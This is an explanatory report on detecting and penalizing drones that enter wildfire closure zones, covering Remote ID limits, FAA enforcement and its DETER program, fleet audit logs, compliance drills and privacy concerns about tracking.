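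Anyone within range who has a suitable phone or receiver can read a drone's Remote ID broadcast. Matching the serial number to an owner requires access to the FAA's registry, which isn't public. GAO's *Drones* (2024), an audit for Congress, found that police had to ask one of the FAA's 25 law enforcement assistance agents, who typically answered within 48 hours. A hobbyist's flight may last only 20 minutes. All seven law enforcement agencies the auditors asked said having to go through the FAA would significantly delay their response, and local police knew little about Remote ID.

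Access to drone registration data has since improved. By January 2026 the FAA had built DiSCVR, an interface that lets authorized users retrieve a drone's registration, and in March it showed state and local police an application that displays this data. But GAO noted that the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, chose not to take part and has no direct access. The FBI's task force at Spokane could still find pilots from their radio signals, but it would probably have to ask another agency to identify one who had already driven home. The Department of Homeland Security had planned to complete its own Remote ID application by August 31, 2025, but GAO still lists the related recommendation as open.

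Limited detection range is a bigger problem at a fire. University researchers working for the FAA placed Remote ID sensors near airports for ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025) and recorded more than 6,000 flights. The sensors picked up drones reliably within a mile and almost never beyond ten, according to McNabb (2025), in *Three Take-Aways From the FAA’s Assure A50 sUAS Traffic Analysis Study*. The U.S. Wildland Fire Service expects the battery-powered detector it is testing this season to have a range of four to five miles, depending on terrain, vegetation and interference (*UAS Detection System Test and Evaluation 2026*, 2026).

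In a zone like the Eaton Fire's, with a radius of about 5.75 miles, one detector at the center would cover between half and three-quarters of the area if its range were four to five miles, but only 3 percent if its range were one mile. The agency says it may deploy several detectors at once, which seems necessary unless the ground is very open.

Many drones also don't broadcast Remote ID. McNabb reports that barely half of registered commercial drones and about a third of recreational ones did so during the study. Those shares are uncertain because a Remote ID sensor can't count drones that send no signal, and some registered drones may not have flown. The lightest recreational drones are generally exempt from broadcasting.

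A drone could also broadcast a false identity. *TBRD* (2025) points out that the FAA's rule does not require messages to be authenticated, so someone with a cheap transmitter could make an innocent person's drone appear to be flying over a fire. The paper proposes that each drone attach a code to its messages, calculated with a secret key, and publish the key shortly afterwards. A receiver can then check that the sender held the key before it became public. Until drones do something like this, investigators can use a Remote ID record as a lead, but it is not proof on its own.

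The last gap is that nobody keeps a central record of drone flights. If no receiver was in range during a flight, an auditor can't later find out who was flying. The FAA first proposed that drones also report over the internet, but it dropped this requirement in *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) and acknowledged that it had not anticipated many of the difficulties. In May 2026, the FAA told congressional auditors that its pending rule on long-distance flights would offer a way to provide networked data.

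### Why raw counts mislead

Lyndsay Johnson, who works on aviation safety at the Forest Service, told Avitt that the true number of incursions in 2025 was probably higher than the agency's count, because poor visibility and a shortage of equipment limit detection. The true number is roughly the number detected divided by the share of incursions that detectors catch. For example, the 26 drones detected at Spokane on August 2 would mean a true total of about 87 if the equipment caught 30 percent of them, 52 if it caught half, and 29 if it caught 90 percent.

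Nobody has published d, the share of drones that detection equipment records, for a wildfire, but agencies could estimate it by comparing the equipment's records with an independent list of crew sightings. Suppose crews saw ten drones in a day and the equipment recorded five of those ten. This suggests that d is about half, so if the equipment recorded 26 drones in all, the total was about 52. The estimated total is too low if the drones that are easy to see are also easy to detect, for instance because both lists miss small drones flying behind a ridge.

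Counts can also be too high. A pilot who lands, changes the battery and takes off again may be counted twice. Checking serial numbers would remove such duplicates, and the Wildland Fire Service plans to use its records to identify repeat offenders.

Even a perfect count wouldn't show whether pilots were behaving better or worse, because that depends on how many drones flew nearby. In this invented example, reported incursions double for three different reasons:

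| | Flights near fires | Share that enter a zone | True incursions | Share detected | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 4% | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| More drones, or more fires near cities | 2,000 | 4% | 80 | 50% | 40 |
| Better detectors | 1,000 | 4% | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| Worse behavior | 1,000 | 8% | 80 | 50% | 40 |

Only the case in the last row warrants tougher enforcement, but the reported figure is the same in all three rows. Several of these causes probably contributed to the 2025 rise.

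No wildfire agency has published a compliance rate, but researchers have calculated one for controlled airspace. In 2019, a team at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University compared detected drone flights with LAANC approvals. Only 19 of 271 flights, or 7 percent, matched an approval, according to *Most Drones in Controlled Airspace Lack FAA Approval*. The figure is old, and some pilots may have had permission by another route. A fire agency could calculate its own rate by counting the drones just outside a zone as well as those inside it.

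The FAA-funded researchers have begun a larger study in several cities. Their preliminary results, in ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic*, show mostly short, low flights close to the operator, but also many flights above the heights that the FAA's maps allow. The researchers also found problems with data quality.

### From detection to penalty

At Spokane, the task force's part ended when it had found the pilots and referred them to the FAA. The FAA's ordinary procedure then has three steps:

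1. FAA inspectors investigate and write a report, which their managers review.
2. FAA lawyers check the evidence and the law. They can then propose a fine, propose to suspend or revoke the pilot's certificate, or revoke it immediately in an emergency.
3. The pilot accepts the penalty or contests it.

The sheriff's office said it had referred "citations", but a referral only begins the FAA's handling of a case. Local police can enforce state laws, such as those on reckless endangerment, while the FAA claims sole authority over aviation safety. An official in Grant County, Washington, is promoting a state law that would make it a crime to fly drones at wildfires. Local officers could then bring cases themselves, if a court found that the law didn't conflict with federal rules.

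Federal prosecutors can also bring criminal charges, as they did over the Palisades collision. The published maximum penalties differ partly because they belong to different offenses:

| Consequence | Who imposes it | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Civil fine | FAA | $75,000 per violation |
| Loss of certificate | FAA | Revocation |
| Misdemeanor of unsafe drone operation | Federal court | One year in prison |
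| Interfering with firefighting on public lands | Federal court | Two years in prison |

Avitt's lower civil figure of $20,000 probably comes from a separate federal penalty for interfering with emergency work. *FBI Task Force Grounds Drones Disrupting Wash. Wildfire Response* lists two years in prison together with a $100,000 fine. In the worst case, a pilot may face both the FAA's fine and a criminal sentence.

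Actual penalties are much lower and uncommon. In its enforcement summary for 2025, the FAA (2026) reported fines for 18 operations, from $1,771 to $36,770, and action against eight pilots' licenses. The largest fine was for flying near emergency aircraft at a wildfire on April 4, 2023. If the FAA imposed it in 2025, as the summary indicates, the case took at least 21 months. The interagency count alone includes 53 wildfire incursions in 2025, while the 18 fines also cover violations at stadiums, a music festival and the president's Florida home.

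A high maximum fine deters few people if they don't expect to pay it. If one incursion in 50 led to a fine of $36,770, the average fine per incursion would be about $735. A $5,000 fine imposed soon after the flight for one incursion in four would average $1,250.

### The FAA's 2026 enforcement changes

The FAA changed its policy twice in early 2026, both times citing the president's June 2025 order on drones. A January 21 bulletin requires legal action whenever a drone operation endangers the public, violates an airspace restriction or furthers another crime. Until then, inspectors could settle a case informally if the pilot had been careless but was willing to comply.

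The second change, effective April 17, is the Drone Expedited and Targeted Enforcement Response program (DETER), which offers pilots a quick settlement (FAA, Federal Register, 2026). The FAA sends the pilot a violation notice by courier, and also by email if it has an email address. To settle, the pilot has ten days from the date of issue to pay a reduced fine or surrender the certificate for a reduced suspension, and to complete any corrective action. The pilot also accepts a permanent finding of violation and gives up the right to appeal. A pilot who declines goes through the ordinary process.

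The FAA's DETER program is open only to individuals with no earlier drone violation, and each can use it only once. The FAA excludes cases involving weapons, drugs, alcohol, other crimes, egregious conduct, pilots who show they aren't qualified, and violations of restrictions around the president. It does not exclude violations of wildfire restrictions by name, but it chooses where and when the program applies, and will start with selected places at times when it expects many drones. Ian Arendt, a lawyer for the pilots' association, writes in AOPA's *To DETER, or not to DETER* (2026) that he thinks these could include areas of aerial firefighting.

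Arendt mainly objects that DETER seems to skip the legal review that the FAA itself calls necessary for fairness. The notice carries the number of an investigative report, so an inspector has at least opened a case, but the policy doesn't promise that a lawyer will check the evidence before the notice goes out. The FAA answers that nobody has to accept the offer. That is a fair reply to a pilot who knows what happened, but a weaker one to someone whose serial number another drone may have broadcast, and who has ten days to decide whether to pay a small fine or fight a larger one. The FAA could reduce the risk of penalizing the wrong person by requiring a second source, such as an officer's interview with the pilot, before it sends a notice based on Remote ID.

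The DETER program doesn't cover fleets because it applies only to individuals, not companies. Commercial UAV News gives the hypothetical example of a fire department receiving an expedited DETER notice after a drone flight, but under the published policy only the pilot could receive one. A company faces the ordinary process, in which the FAA can count each flight separately. In August the FAA (2026) proposed a fine of $289,215, or about $19,300 per flight, against Gorge Drones, which it accuses of 15 unauthorized fertilizer flights. The case didn't involve a closed area, but at the same rate a fleet that sent 50 drones through a zone because of one bad update would face a proposed fine of about $964,000.

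### What an audit of a fleet would need

With a hobby drone, the auditor starts from an intrusion and looks for the pilot. With a fleet, the operator is known and the question is how well its system works. A useful log would let the auditor reconstruct each closure. In this invented example, a delivery company has 12 drones inside a new zone:

| Record | Example | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
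| The zone as received | Five corners, surface to 7,000 feet | Whether the fleet had the right boundary |
| Times of publication and receipt | 2:00:00 and 2:00:40 p.m. | How long the company waited for the data |
| The decision | At 2:00:55, eight drones to leave and three to land | Whether the software followed the company's own rule |
| The last departure or landing without permission to stay | 2:07:30 | How long the drones were in the way |
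| Every override | One drone, approved by the official in charge until 2:30 | Who let it stay, and on what terms |

The logged times show how much each step added to the delay. The data took 40 seconds to arrive, the software took 15 seconds to decide, and the drones took another 6 minutes 35 seconds to clear the area. If the publisher had sent the record an hour late, the log would show it, and the company could cite that in its defense.

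The log should also include every successful download that contained no new zones, to show that the feed was working. The company's clocks must agree with an official time source, because an error of 30 seconds could change whether the company appears to meet California's two-minute limit. The auditor needs the software version, since an update may change how every drone responds.

Unlike a detector, a fleet log includes the flights that complied, so an auditor can calculate a violation rate. If 400 flights encountered a new zone during a year and three entered it, the rate is 0.75 percent, which the auditor can compare with the previous year's rate or another company's. To check that the log is accurate, the auditor could compare a sample of its entries with records from receivers at fires. If a receiver recorded a drone inside the zone at 2:09 but the log showed that it had left by 2:07,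 the discrepancy would need an explanation.

### What regulators collect from robotaxi companies

No US regulator routinely collects records of robotaxi companies' compliance with temporary exclusion zones, though California comes closest. According to the California DMV, the state's 2026 rules require companies to submit operating data every month or quarter and allow the DMV to request specific information about an incident on a public road.

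The DMV also stopped requiring a report every time a test driver switched off the automated system, including as a precaution, because those reports gave little insight into safety. Companies now report failures that prevent the system from reliably doing its share of the driving and make the test driver take over. For cars with nobody inside, they report immobilizations, including cases where a person has to get in and drive the car away. A car that blocked an ambulance in California, as one did in Dallas, should therefore appear in the state's data.

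These reports would still omit much of the information needed to audit a closure. The DMV has no routine way to learn when a geofencing message arrived or when the last car left. A car that drove into an avoidance area, kept moving and hit nothing might not appear in any report unless a police officer sent a notice of noncompliance. The DMV could ask for the log after a serious incident, but the company might not have kept it. Requiring companies to store the five records above for each message would be a small burden on them.

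At the federal level, NHTSA receives crash reports and recall reports, which reveal failures but not how often the cars obey.

### Drills with test zones

An authority could check compliance before an emergency by publishing a test zone, marked as a test in the data, and measuring how long each company takes to clear it. The test zone should go out on the same feed as real ones, because a drill on a separate channel wouldn't reveal faults in that feed. The authority should choose an area where a sudden landing would be safe, and stop the drill if a real emergency begins.

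The FAA is the natural choice to organize drills for drones, with a fire agency providing detectors to check the companies' logs. For road vehicles, a city's fire department could run the drill while the DMV observes. California's geofencing messages are only for real emergencies, so officials there would need the companies' agreement or a change in the law to send one for practice. Companies should also run their own tests, but they will tend to schedule them for quiet times.

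Existing exercises have purposes other than auditing compliance. *CUAS Hub's Former Colonel Shares Lessons from Oklahoma Emergency Drone Integration Exercise* describes one meant to improve how agencies work together when they fly drones in a disaster. Riley, the former colonel, said a lack of airspace management tools and standard methods was holding this work back. That gap is a reason to include private fleets in such exercises, since they would have to leave the same airspace.

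A few successful drills are weak evidence of compliance. A fleet that fails one time in ten would still pass 20 drills in a row about 12 percent of the time. It takes about 300 passes in a row to make a failure rate of 1 percent unlikely. Testing 300 drones in one drill doesn't provide the same evidence, because they run the same software and would probably all pass or all fail. Drills are better at finding faults than at showing that there are none, so the organizer should vary the conditions, such as by cutting the data link or drawing the zone over the drones' home base.

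### Privacy objections to tracking

Remote ID gives a pilot's position to anyone nearby with a receiver, including a neighbor angry about the noise or a thief who wants the drone. A permanent record would also show where each person flies. The FAA's ban on drone flights near immigration agents' vehicles particularly worries reporters, because officials could use the same data to find whoever was filming them. Fleet logs put customers at risk because they contain the home addresses of people receiving drone deliveries and the journeys of robotaxi passengers.

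Remote ID gives pilots some privacy because the broadcast contains no name and the Privacy Act limits what the FAA may disclose from its registry. Pilots may eventually be able to broadcast a temporary session ID instead of the serial number, which would prevent a neighbor from recognizing the same drone from week to week but still let the FAA trace it. The broadcast would still reveal the pilot's location. Officers need that location to reach the pilot before the flight ends, so removing it would weaken enforcement during the flight.

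Encryption could let only officials read a drone's position, though every fire crew and police department would need a working key. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) finds a significant gap between research on such methods and technology ready for use, and no regulator has adopted a standard that protects privacy.

Compromise is easier in fleet audits, because the auditor doesn't need details of every journey. A company could keep detailed positions only for machines that were inside a zone or close to its edge while it was in force, replace customers' names with codes, and delete the records after a fixed period unless an investigation was open. For its other journeys, it would need to report only a total, which is enough to calculate a rate. The regulator should also log each time its own staff open the detailed records.
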